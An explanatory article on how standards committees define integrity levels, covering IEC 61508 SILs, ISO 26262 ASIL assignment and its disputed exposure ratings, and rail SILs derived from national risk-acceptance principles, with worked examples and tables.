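# How integrity levels and risk tiers are set in standards committees

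## What a level scheme is and how a committee writes one

A level scheme sorts products, systems or safety functions into a few ordered grades of risk and sets requirements for each. Car makers and railway suppliers grade their electronics this way, regulators grade medical devices, and lawmakers and AI companies have begun to grade AI systems. Committees of experts draft most of the engineering schemes, and national standards bodies comment and vote on the drafts before publication.

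If the pressure in a gas vessel climbs too far, the vessel bursts and may kill someone nearby, so its designers add a safety function: a valve that opens within two seconds once the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. They must then decide how dependable the valve must be, along with the sensor and controller that operate it. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes international standards for electrical equipment, uses this example in an overview of the field and requires the function to cut the risk by a factor of 150 (IEC, 2022). The function may then fail on at most one in every 150 occasions when it is needed, which puts it at safety integrity level 2, or SIL 2, on a scale of four where 4 is the strictest. The level determines how carefully engineers must design, check and maintain the equipment.

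A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the gas under pressure. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines severity with how often the harm occurs.

### The two halves of a scheme

Every level scheme has an assignment rule, which turns facts about a case into a level, and a set of requirements for each level. Redmill drew this arrangement as a bowtie in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*. On the left, a broad risk assessment narrows to a single level, the knot in the middle. On the right, that level leads to the many techniques, checks and management procedures that developers must use.

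A second example from IEC shows the left side at work. Suppose that a plant without any safety function would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80 stretches that to one death in about 800 years. The severity stays the same, and only the frequency falls. The committee behind the SIL scale set out the general sum in a draft of its standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997):

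highest acceptable probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency of the harm ÷ frequency without protection

If the most that anyone will tolerate is one death in 800 years, the calculation is 1/800 divided by 1/10, or 0.0125, which falls in the band for SIL 1. If the limit were one death in 2,000 years, the result would be 0.005 and the function would need SIL 2. The level changes for the same plant because the judgement about how much risk is tolerable has changed. The committee declined to make that judgement, and its draft leaves the tolerable frequency to discussion between regulators, those who create the risk and those exposed to it. Brazendale (1995) explained in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that the appropriate level of safety is a legal question, outside the scope of a technical standard.

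A designer could also manipulate the other number in the sum, lowering the level by claiming that the plant's ordinary controls almost never fail, so the protection is rarely needed. According to Brazendale, who worked at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, the committee guarded against this by limiting what designers may claim. They may not claim that the control system needs the protection less often than once in 10 years unless that system itself goes through the standard's process.

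On the right side of the bowtie, the requirements grow stricter as the level rises. Bell, also of HSE and a former chair of the IEC working group on functional safety, described tables that rate each software technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. For microprocessors and other hardware whose failures are hard to predict, SIL 1 in Brazendale's extract from the draft requires only periodic tests that would reveal hidden faults. At SIL 4 the function must keep working with two faults present, and automatic diagnostics must catch nearly all faults while the system runs.

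Redmill pointed out that engineers could do without levels. They could write "no more than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour" into a specification and choose their techniques from that figure. A level is shorthand, but it is useful to a committee, which can agree on four columns of requirements but could not write one for every possible failure rate.

### Why software called for graded rigour

Engineers once treated safety largely as a matter of reliability. They combined the failure rates of individual components in a diagram called a fault tree to get a figure for the whole system. The method works for random failures, which come from physical wear or chance, because records from thousands of similar parts show roughly how often a relay sticks or a sensor corrodes.

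A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) describes an example in a chemical reactor under computer control. The programmers had set the computer to leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. They had also programmed it to increase the flow of cooling water just after a catalyst was added. A fault arose after the catalyst was added but before the flow increased, so the computer held the cooling water at its old rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve. This happened even though every component did its job and someone had carried out a hazard analysis beforehand.

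Nobody could have found a failure rate for that mistake in a component database, and a spare computer running the same program would have frozen the water flow in the same way. The IEC draft of 1997 states the general principle that duplicate channels of identical hardware work very well against random failures but do little against systematic ones.

Redmill noted that software does not wear out, so all of its failures are systematic. Testing cannot show that software meets the SIL 4 limit for a function that works continuously, which is one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours. A single installation would need more than 11,000 years to run for that long.

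HSE's own case files supported this. Its investigators traced 34 incidents involving control systems to the stage of work where the main cause arose. They attributed 44 percent to the specification, 15 percent to design and implementation, 6 percent to installation and commissioning, 15 percent to operation and maintenance, and 20 percent to changes made after commissioning. Nearly two thirds of the main causes therefore arose before the equipment entered service. Brazendale cautioned that the sample was too small to be statistically significant, though he cited separate studies of software that also found most faults in the specification.

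The committees chose to grade the rigour of the work. Even if nobody can measure whether a program fails once in 10⁸ hours, a standard can demand more careful specification, review and testing as more lives come to depend on it. The introduction to the second edition of IEC's standard (2010) says that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets developers claim the numerical target if they have met all the requirements. Redmill was uneasy about claims of this kind. He wrote that the match between a SIL and a set of techniques rests on value judgements, and that a team can follow every technique without reaching the failure rate. The number behind a SIL is a prediction that engineers can check against data for hardware, but for software it mostly determines how much rigour the standard requires.

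### From national guidelines to IEC 61508

In 1981 HSE issued a booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, about how computer control would change industrial safety. It followed this in 1987 with guidelines on programmable electronic systems, the general name for computer-based controls. By then plants were handing safety tasks to computers, and the problems Bell lists from those years are typical of systematic failure: poor planning, inadequate safety requirements, weak validation of software, documents that nobody had checked against the plant, and justified doubts about the competence of the people involved. According to Brazendale, the responses to the 1987 guidelines showed a demand for one generic standard that any industry could use.

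German engineers came to the subject from process plants. In Pepperl+Fuchs' *On the Safe Side* (2022), an interview with two specialists at the sensor maker, Werner Bansemir dates the official start of the field to a 1966 German guideline on securing process plants. He says the accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 pushed lawmakers and operators towards more methodical rules. His colleague Stefanie Arnold says DIN V 19250, which never became more than a pre-standard, was the first standard to describe a hazard with a risk graph, and that its eight requirement classes led to the four SILs. The May 1994 edition, DIN's *Control technology; fundamental safety aspects to be considered* (1994), ran to 16 pages. DIN, the German national standards body, has since withdrawn it and refers readers to IEC 61508.

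A risk graph is a decision tree that needs no failure statistics. In the version in the IEC committee's 1997 draft, the user first places the consequence of the hazardous event in one of four grades. The user then grades how often and how long people are in the danger zone, and whether they could avoid the harm, with two grades for each. The graph groups the sixteen possible combinations into six rows. Finally, the user picks one of three columns for the probability of the unwanted event, given any other protection in place, and reads off the level. The committee set the shape of the tree but left each industry to define the grades, so the graph cannot assign a level until someone decides, for example, what counts as "frequent" exposure.

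The British and German work came together in the IEC, where two working groups drafted a standard numbered IEC 1508. Brazendale saw "a convergence of standards taking place": the draft's hardware part resembled another German pre-standard, VDE 0801, which German certifiers were already using to approve industrial safety controllers. The IEC renumbered the text as IEC 61508 and published it in seven parts. IEC's introduction to the series (2005) dates Parts 1, 3, 4 and 5 to 1998 and Parts 2, 6 and 7 to 2000.

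IEC 61508 is a generic standard, and its drafters meant other committees to build on it. The process, nuclear and machinery industries have their own versions. Rail standards use the same four SILs, while the car industry switched to a separate scale, the automotive safety integrity levels A to D. Standards that share the SIL label may assign it by different rules, so "SIL 3" can mean different things to two engineers. Redmill compared IEC 61508, which derives the SIL from the risk reduction needed, with a 1996 British defence standard, which sets the SIL of the first safety function from accident severity alone.

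### The two SIL tables

IEC 61508 defines its levels in two tables, one for each way of using a safety function. A low-demand function has to act only when something goes wrong, no more than about once a year, like the valve on the pressure vessel. A high-demand or continuous function operates often or all the time, like a controller that keeps a turbine below a dangerous speed. The columns below show both tables, with figures from IEC (1997), the final draft of Part 1.

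| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The figures on the right are 10,000 times smaller almost entirely because they are in different units, though they make continuous functions look far safer than low-demand functions of the same level. In the drafts that Brazendale and Wilson and Black described, the right-hand column counted failures per year and had the same numbers as the left. A function that has to act once a year and fails on one demand in 1,000 will fail dangerously about once in 1,000 years, or 10⁻³ times a year. A year has 8,760 hours, which engineers round to 10⁴. Dividing 10⁻³ by 10⁴ gives 10⁻⁷ per hour,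 and both figures mark the upper edge of SIL 3. The match is exact only at one demand a year. A valve that has to act once a decade would let through a tenth as many accidents as one at the same level that has to act once a year.

The tables also set the lowest failure figures anyone may claim for a single safety-related system, 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The committee chose these values because it considered them the limit of what complex electronics could achieve at the time.

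### From proposal to publication

An international standard begins as a proposal to a technical committee. Under the joint directives of the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the proposal goes ahead if two thirds of the committee's participating members who vote support it and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, commit experts to the work. Those experts form a working group and write the draft, serving in a personal capacity rather than as national representatives.

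Each country's standards body sets up a mirror committee to follow the international work and put forward the national view. For IEC 61508, the parent body is IEC subcommittee 65A, and DIN's catalogue entry for the standard (2011) lists the German mirror committee as DKE/GK 914. The mirror committees comment on the working group's committee draft, and the working group answers the comments and redrafts, sometimes more than once. The draft then goes to enquiry, a vote of about 12 weeks during which national bodies also invite public comments. If the vote succeeds but the text still needs technical changes, a final draft goes out for a last yes-or-no vote before publication.

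The parts of one standard can move through these stages at different speeds. Wilson and Black reported in 1997 that Parts 1, 3, 4 and 5 of the SIL standard were a stage ahead of Parts 2, 6 and 7, which explains the two publication dates. For the current revision, DIN's project record for Part 1 (2025) dates the start of the German project to March 2023 and lists an enquiry draft from 2025. The draft has both an IEC number and a European one because IEC and the European organisation put such drafts to the vote in parallel.

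An enquiry draft or final draft passes an ISO or IEC vote if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. The second condition is often harder to meet. If only participating members vote, a draft needs three quarters of the votes in favour, so 70 percent support is not enough.

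CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and for electrical subjects, approve a standard only if at least 55 percent of the members who vote support it and those supporters' countries hold at least 65 percent of the population of all the countries voting. A few large countries can therefore block a text that most members want. Once a standard is approved, every member, including those that voted no, must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Members of the IEC, an international body, undertake only to apply its publications "to the maximum extent possible".

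Consensus is separate from these counts. ISO and IEC define it as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also have tried to take all views into account and reconcile the arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity. Before a draft goes to enquiry, the committee's leadership judges whether it has consensus. If there is doubt, a two-thirds majority of participating members can be enough.

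Wilson and Black, from HSE and the oil company BP, described how a committee wrote the SIL standard. Most of the difficult disputes had non-technical causes. Countries had different laws on risk and different relations between companies and regulators, each industry had its own practice, and some participants feared that existing plants would have to meet the new rules. When some countries objected that safety management was outside the group's remit, the drafters reworded several paragraphs and retitled the section "Management of Functional Safety". Elsewhere they worded requirements to allow several ways of meeting them, or put the alternatives in an informative annex, which users need not follow.

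The 1997 draft put a calculation, a risk graph and a severity matrix for assigning a safety integrity level (SIL) in annexes marked as information only. The 2010 edition repeats that the standard does not set a SIL for any safety function or prescribe how to find one. The countries could agree on a scale and on what each level requires, but they left it to each industry's committees and to national law to determine which hazards belong at which level.

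### Standards that support European law

Standards are voluntary in principle, but European law gives some of them more weight under the "New Approach" to product rules, which the Council of the European Communities adopted in May 1985. Lawmakers had previously tried to write technical detail into the directives themselves, which was slow. Under the New Approach, the law states only essential requirements, such as that a machine's control system must not create a hazardous situation when it fails. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies to write standards that show how to meet those requirements.

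A standard written for this purpose is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a manufacturer who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may comply in another way, but then has to prove compliance without that presumption. Many companies treat a cited standard as the normal way to comply, so a committee's decision about levels can have much of the force of law.

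The legal effect applies only to a particular edition of a standard. EN 62061, which borrows its SILs from IEC 61508, and EN ISO 13849-1, which uses a related scale of performance levels, are both standards for machine controls. Both were harmonised under the EU's Machinery Directive when ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, compared them, but the Commission had not yet finished harmonising the 2021 editions. A company that used the newest edition of either standard at that time could not yet rely on it for the presumption of conformity.

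## Choosing the factors: automotive integrity levels

IEC 61508 left each industry to decide which hazards belong at which level. A committee doing this must first choose its factors, the facts about a case that may raise or lower the level. Any fact it leaves out has no effect on the level, however much it matters to the people at risk. The car industry tried several sets of factors before it settled on three. A useful example for comparing these sets is an electronic fault that brakes a car hard at motorway speed without any action by the driver.

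### Three earlier answers

IEC 61508 sets the level by calculating the risk reduction needed, so anything that makes the braking accident rarer lowers the level. Redmill added that the calculation needs a very strong argument that the equipment and its protection fail independently. That argument is hard to make for a car in which one controller both operates the brakes and checks that they work.

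The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a British group, chose a different factor in its *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software* of 1994. MISRA's *Functional safety* describes the guidelines as the car industry's first guidance on the subject. According to Redmill, the drafters considered the final outcome of a vehicle fault too speculative to grade, because one cannot say in advance whether it will end in a crash or how bad the crash will be. They thought it easier to predict whether the people in the car could still control it. The user finds the worst result of a failure and places it in one of five categories:

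| Level | Effect on control of the car | How likely the failure may be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nuisance only | Reasonably possible |
| 1 | Distracting | Unlikely |
| 2 | Debilitating | Remote |
| 3 | Difficult to control | Very remote |
| 4 | Uncontrollable | Extremely improbable |

The drafters gave no numerical failure rates because nobody could confirm them for software. The braking fault would probably be rated level 3 or 4, depending on how much the assessor thinks a driver could do about it.

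The British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 (1996) starts from the severity of the accident. A safety function that is the only protection against an accident, or the first of several, needs SIL 4 if the accident would be catastrophic, SIL 3 if critical and SIL 2 if marginal. If designers add a second function, its level depends on both the severity of the accident and how likely the first function is to fail. Designers often have to add one, because the standard limits the failure rate they may claim for each level. They may claim no better than "remote" for a SIL 4 function, so a single function cannot bring a catastrophic risk down from "probable" to "improbable".

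If the braking fault could occur only in freezing fog, the rarity of the fog would lower the integrity level under IEC 61508. It would not change the level under the MISRA guidelines, or the level of the first function under the defence standard.

### Why carmakers turned away from IEC 61508

Ross (2016) writes in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* that German carmakers took notice of IEC 61508 when it became a German standard in 2001. Ross had sold safety controllers for industrial plants before he moved to the brake maker Continental Teves in 2004 and joined the German drafting group. That group, AK16, grew out of correspondence between the German car industry association (VDA) and the association of the TÜV inspection companies. It belonged to FAKRA, a body of experts from carmakers and their suppliers.

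The drafters had most difficulty with "equipment under control", a central concept in IEC 61508. In a chemical plant this is the reactor, and engineers add safety functions to protect people from it. An accident then happens only if the equipment and the safety function fail at the same time. Ross gave a hydraulic brake with an electronic monitor as an example of a car system that would fit this model. Many newer functions do not fit, because the electronics themselves steer or brake the car, with no separate protection system. ISO 26262 does not use the term and allows developers to treat a vehicle function as safety-related in its own right.

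A vehicle function can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong for the situation. Ross found it hard to see how developers could establish that a function was adequate without the concept of equipment under control or the distinction between low-demand and continuous functions.

There were also practical motives. *Safe proceed*, an article on the draft standard, mentions cars with up to 100 microprocessors and software controlling 85 percent of their functions, and a need for rules that carmakers could pass down to their suppliers. Many electronic systems already on the road did not meet IEC 61508, yet drivers had accepted them. According to the National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, industry bodies in Europe also had a regulatory reason to write guidance, because authorities there review a manufacturer's safety work before they approve a new model,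 whereas manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars.

### The drafting of ISO 26262

AK16 sketched the structure of the new standard in 2004 and contacted committees in other countries, especially in France. The draft circulated as the "FAKRA-Norm" until the ISO working group held its first meeting, in Berlin from 31 October to 2 November 2005. France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and Japan, the United States, Sweden and Britain also took part. British companies worked through MISRA, where around 20 specialists comment on drafts and write technical content, which the British standards body BSI feeds into the international work.

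Ross recalled that in 2005 everybody wanted a lean standard. ISO published the main parts in November 2011, and the full set ran to ten parts with about 1,000 requirements. Even so, the text included only a fraction of the methods the experts had discussed, some of them as footnotes. Ross called the wording a compromise, and the countries used some terms so differently that ISO did not produce its usual French version. No government required companies to use the standard, but Automotive IQ's *Car safety* reports that manufacturers adopted it quickly. The working group is now revising it again. Fraunhofer IKS's *Interview with Moritz Schneider* names Schneider, a safety expert at BMW, as the group's chair. BSI's *AUE/32/1*, the British mirror committee's page, shows that drafts of several parts opened for public comment on 14 October 2026.

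The 2011 edition grades each hazard by three factors: severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm.

Ross's foreword does not credit any person or delegation with this choice. In the German edition, *Funktionale Sicherheit im Automobil*, he wrote that the Germans had developed *Rahmenbedingungen*, the general conditions for the standard, with the French. The English edition calls these "concrete parameters", which could be taken to mean the three factors. MISRA traces controllability to its own 1994 guidelines and to European research projects in a programme called DRIVE Safely. MISRA has an interest in claiming this, but the dates support it, because the guidelines came out about ten years before the international work began.

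The rest probably came from the older German risk graph. Its first three factors closely match the car standard's severity, exposure and controllability. The fourth, the probability of the unwanted event, has no counterpart in the standard's rule for assigning the level.

That omission was the main trade. Annex B of Part 3, which Ross reproduces, describes risk as

R = F(f, C, S), with f = E × λ

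where S is severity, C is controllability and f is how often the hazardous event occurs. The frequency f depends in turn on the exposure E and on λ, the failure rate of the system. The level depends on S, E and C, and λ plays no part. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) explains that engineers can therefore assign the level before they know the detailed design. They also cannot lower it by promising reliable components. The level instead determines how hard they must work to keep λ small.

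*Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle* (2012) lists this separation from component failure rates among the standard's strengths and calls it a departure from IEC 61508. The drawback is that the level no longer comes from a stated tolerable risk. The standard is meant to avoid "unreasonable risk", but *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a study for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, found no further definition of that phrase in the text.

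### The ASIL table

An engineer who rates a hazard picks one class for each factor. Automotive IQ gives the classes as follows:

- **Severity:** S1 is light to moderate injury, S2 is severe injury that the victim will probably survive, and S3 is injury that is fatal or may well be.
- **Exposure:** the classes run from E1, very low probability, to E4, high probability.
- **Controllability:** C1 is simple to control, C2 is a situation in which most drivers could prevent injury, and C3 is difficult or impossible to control.

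Each scale also has a zero class, for cases with no injuries, an incredibly unlikely situation or a fault that anyone can handle. A zero on any factor means that the hazard needs no automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The other combinations give this table, in which QM stands for quality management and means that a company's ordinary quality procedures are enough:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
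|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the three class numbers reproduces the whole table. A total of 6 or less gives QM, 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Half of the 36 combinations are QM, and only one is D.

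The sum is a convenient way to remember the table, but it does not measure risk. Joseph Miller, a US member of the working group, explains in O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications* that nobody calculates a risk value under ISO 26262. Engineers estimate the factors separately and then combine them.

Still, the sum shows that the committee counted one step on any scale the same as one step on any other. This has some logic for exposure and controllability, which both stand for probabilities. If each step multiplied the probability by the same amount, adding the class numbers would be equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, as with logarithms. But no measurement shows that a probable death is exactly one step worse than a severe injury, so the severity scale rests on a value judgement, and it has odd results. A fault that could kill in a very rare situation where the driver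 is helpless (S3, E1, C3) gets ASIL A, as does a fault that could cause light injuries in everyday driving and that most drivers could handle (S1, E4, C2).

The level applies to a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard without a command", and one system usually has several goals. In a dissertation on fully electromechanical brakes, Schrade derived several goals for a single brake system and found that it must guarantee at least gentle braking with ASIL D.

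### A disputed step in exposure

With the motorway braking fault, a car behind may hit the braking car at high speed, so the severity is S3. The driver has no time to react and may be unable to release the brakes, so the controllability is C3. The integrity level then depends on exposure.

One engineer defines the situation as "driving on a motorway". The standard's guide assigns E4 to situations that take up more than 10 percent of driving time, and many cars spend more than that on motorways. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D.

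A second engineer objects that the fault is unlikely to kill anyone unless another vehicle is close behind. Suppose the car spends 30 percent of its driving time on motorways and has a vehicle close behind it for a quarter of that. The dangerous situation then takes up 7.5 percent of driving time, which is E3, and the fault drops to ASIL C. A third engineer counts only wet roads, which account for a tenth of that 7.5 percent. The exposure is then 0.75 percent, which is E2, and the fault drops to ASIL B.

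Czerny, Suchala and Runyon (2014) sided with the second engineer in *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination*. They argued that a fault typically becomes dangerous only when several driving situations coincide, and that an analyst who considers the combination gets a more accurate exposure estimate than one who looks up a single situation in the tables.

Their argument is sound but incomplete, and it gives analysts an easy way to lower the ASIL. A hazard gets the ASIL of its worst scenario, and analysts don't add the scenarios together. An analyst could divide motorway driving by weather, traffic and time of day until each scenario took up less than 1 percent of driving time. Every scenario would then get a low exposure class, although the car still spent 30 percent of its time on motorways. The standard includes an instruction not to choose a level of detail that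 lowers the ASIL inappropriately, but users have to judge what is inappropriate. A reasonable test is whether the harm depends on the added condition. By that test, an analyst could include the vehicle behind, since there may be no collision without it, but not the wet road if the crash would be just as deadly in the dry.

Van Eikema Hommes was more sceptical of exposure and controllability, the two factors that can reduce a severe hazard to a low level. Her example was a car taking a curved motorway exit on adaptive cruise control. In a tight curve, the radar may stop detecting the vehicle ahead, and the car may hit that vehicle. She rated this S3 for severity and E2 for exposure, and the standard's examples suggested C0 or C1 for controllability. These ratings give QM, which leaves a potentially fatal collision to ordinary quality control. She noted that other scenarios might give the same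 hazard a higher level, but she could not see what evidence supported such a favourable controllability class.

Her example falls outside the scope of the 2011 edition, which covers only malfunctions, because the radar in it is working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, now covers such limitations. But her wider objection also applies to malfunctions. To measure controllability properly, a company would have to test a representative sample of drivers with the actual warning lights and controls, which often do not exist yet when engineers assign the ASIL. Exposure data from older cars may also not apply to a new system.

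She therefore suggested using severity alone where valid statistics are missing, as aviation does for software under the DO-178C standard. This is the most cautious choice, but it would put a fault that is dangerous once in a car's lifetime at the same level as one that is dangerous every day. Some in the industry object to the cost, while others reply that mass production spreads it over many cars.

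### What the ASIL leaves out

Neither the table nor the formula behind it includes the number of cars. A steering fault therefore gets the same ASIL in a sports car with 1,000 buyers as in a family car with a million, although it will kill far more people in the family car if both cars are equally likely to fail. The highest severity class, S3, covers any number of deaths, so a crash that kills a lone driver is in the same class as one that kills five passengers.

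An ASIL rates one hazard in one vehicle, so it does not depend on how many vehicles are sold. People in a sports car that sells in small numbers deserve the same protection as those in a popular family car, and a level that depended on sales would change whenever a model sold well. But a regulator cannot tell from an ASIL how many deaths to expect.

Johansson and Sanfridson, two automated-driving engineers, are among those who have proposed starting instead from classes of harm and setting a maximum frequency for each, which they call a quantitative risk norm. They argue that an automated car may face too many situations to list, and that its own decisions change how often it enters dangerous ones. For example, a car that slows down in fog lowers its exposure. Their approach would restore the explicit limit on harm that the ASIL table lacks, but people would have to agree on those limits.

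### Failure-rate targets for hardware

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes ISO 26262 as "not a reliability standard" and says that it sets no precise numbers for acceptable probabilities of failure. That is true of the rule that assigns the level. Numbers return in Part 5, which covers hardware, as limits on how often random failures may violate a safety goal. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* gives them as follows:

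| Level | Limit per hour | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ | required |
| ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ | required |
| ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ | recommended |
| ASIL A | none | no requirement |

The limits do not follow the even steps of the ASIL table. In the braking example, the argument over whether a vehicle is close behind moved the fault from D to C and made the hardware limit ten times looser. The argument over wet roads moved it from C to B, which kept the limit at the same value but changed it from a requirement to a recommendation.

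Part 5 allows a company to take its target from this table, from field data on similar designs that engineers already trust, or from a quantitative analysis of such designs. The last two sources tie the target to what the industry has already achieved. Unlike the calculation in IEC 61508, none of the three starts from a tolerable number of deaths.

The limits are rates per hour of operation for each car, so they don't account for fleet size. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year accumulate 4 × 10⁸ hours. At the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, that fleet could have four violations of a safety goal every year from random hardware failures alone. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have one in about 250 years, yet both manufacturers would have met the same target. Not every violation would hurt someone, since the car may be in a harmless situation at the time.

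### A lower scale for motorcycles

The first edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. When the working group prepared the second, it had to decide whether other vehicles needed their own factors or levels. Electronic Specifier's *Safety first and second* reported that the committee saw no need for a separate specification for lorries and buses. The motorcycle group had already written its own specification, which the committee planned to make a separate part of the standard. The group was also considering its own risk categories.

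Those categories appeared in Part 12 of the 2018 edition. Engineers rate a motorcycle hazard by severity, exposure and controllability to get a motorcycle safety integrity level (MSIL) from A to D. They then convert it to the ASIL one step below, so MSIL D becomes ASIL C, C becomes B, B becomes A, and A becomes QM. The conversion lowers the requirements for a given rating without changing the factors, so no motorcycle function has to meet ASIL D, even if its failure could kill the rider in everyday use.

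## Fixing the numbers: rail safety integrity levels

Rail safety integrity levels (SILs) can start from a stated limit on harm, unlike the car industry's levels. Rail engineers decide how often the railway may kill a person, then work out how often a hazard may arise, such as a signal that shows green while a train stands on the track ahead. This frequency is the tolerable hazard rate, usually stated per hour. The engineers then look up the SIL for that rate in a table.

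CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2007), a technical report on signalling that remained in force until 2018, splits this work between two parties. The railway authority identifies the hazards and sets a tolerable rate for each. The supplier designs the system, divides each rate among the functions that could cause the hazard, and converts the results into SILs. The safety authority must approve both analyses.

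Like the IEC committee before them, the drafters did not say how much risk is tolerable. They left that to national or European law, and European countries had decided it in different ways. The report lists these differences, along with incompatible technology, among the obstacles to running trains across borders.

### Three national principles

British railways work to a standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter (2016), in *A possible universal approach for risk assessments*, describe how British companies put a money value on a reduction in risk and compare it with the cost. Suppose a warning system would prevent one death over its lifetime and society is willing to pay 2 million euros to prevent a death. A company could leave the system out if it cost 20 million euros but would have to install it if it cost 1 million. The acceptable risk depends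 on the price of reducing it, so nobody can state it in advance as a single rate.

Under the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good", a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Engineers can take the tolerable rate from the record of existing equipment, without having to state how many deaths are acceptable. If 50 similar installations had run for 20 years with one dangerous failure between them, the rate would be one in 8.8 million hours, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. But good equipment fails too rarely to provide much data. A single failure is weak evidence for a rate, and a record with no failures gives only a rough upper limit.

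The German principle, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15. The rail standards put this rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one child in 5,000. A new technical system should not add noticeably to that rate for anyone. By convention, engineers allow the system to add at most one twentieth of it, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.

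These principles can lead to different decisions about the same equipment. A signalling system that exposes each passenger to a risk of 10⁻⁶ a year easily meets the German limit. Under the British principle, a cheap improvement would still be compulsory, and under the French one, the system would be unacceptable if its predecessor had been safer.

Swiss Federal Railways, where Bianco and his co-authors work in the signalling department, combines two of the principles. Its engineers first check that no individual runs too high a risk, using the MEM limit of 10⁻⁵ for passengers and a looser 10⁻⁴ for train drivers, who have more influence over whether an accident happens. If the risk is below the limit, they apply ALARP, comparing the cost of each further measure with its benefit.

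In that comparison, Bianco and colleagues count large accidents more heavily because the public reacts more strongly to them. The weight is 0.8 times the square root of the severity, so an accident that kills 25 people counts as 100 deaths. They acknowledge that this kind of weighting is controversial.

### The rail SIL table

Two European standards govern the next step. EN 50126 covers safety and reliability across the railway, and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling. They use this scale:

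| Level | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and per function |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ |
| Basic integrity | 10⁻⁵ or more |

The bands match the hourly column in IEC 61508. Rail has no separate table for functions that rarely have to act.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI in railways, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years. That is right for the strict end of the SIL 4 band, but at the loose end a function may fail about once in 11,000 years. Both figures apply to a single function, so a railway with 1,000 such functions running continuously could average one dangerous failure every 11 to 114 years.

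The latest revision, CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), changes the scale very little. Members finished voting on it in March 2026. The draft that went to enquiry in November 2024 keeps a compulsory annex linking each SIL to a failure rate. The main additions concern reused systems, software tools, cybersecurity and testing. The draft also assigns functions with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ to basic integrity. These previously had no grade, because EN 50126 defined basic integrity as any rate above 10⁻⁵ and SIL 1 ended just below 10⁻⁵.

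### A worked example

Take the German limit of 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year and a passenger who spends 500 hours a year on trains. Suppose that a certain hazard, when it occurs, has a one-in-ten chance of killing that passenger. The tolerable hazard rate is then

10⁻⁵ ÷ (500 × 0.1) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is SIL 2. But this lets one hazard use up the passenger's whole allowance. If the railway has 20 such hazards and they share the allowance equally, each may occur at only 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3.

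Small changes to the inputs can move the result across several levels:

| Inputs | Tolerable rate per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One hazard, 500 hours, one-in-ten chance of death | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 20 hazards, otherwise the same | 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 21 hazards, otherwise the same | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
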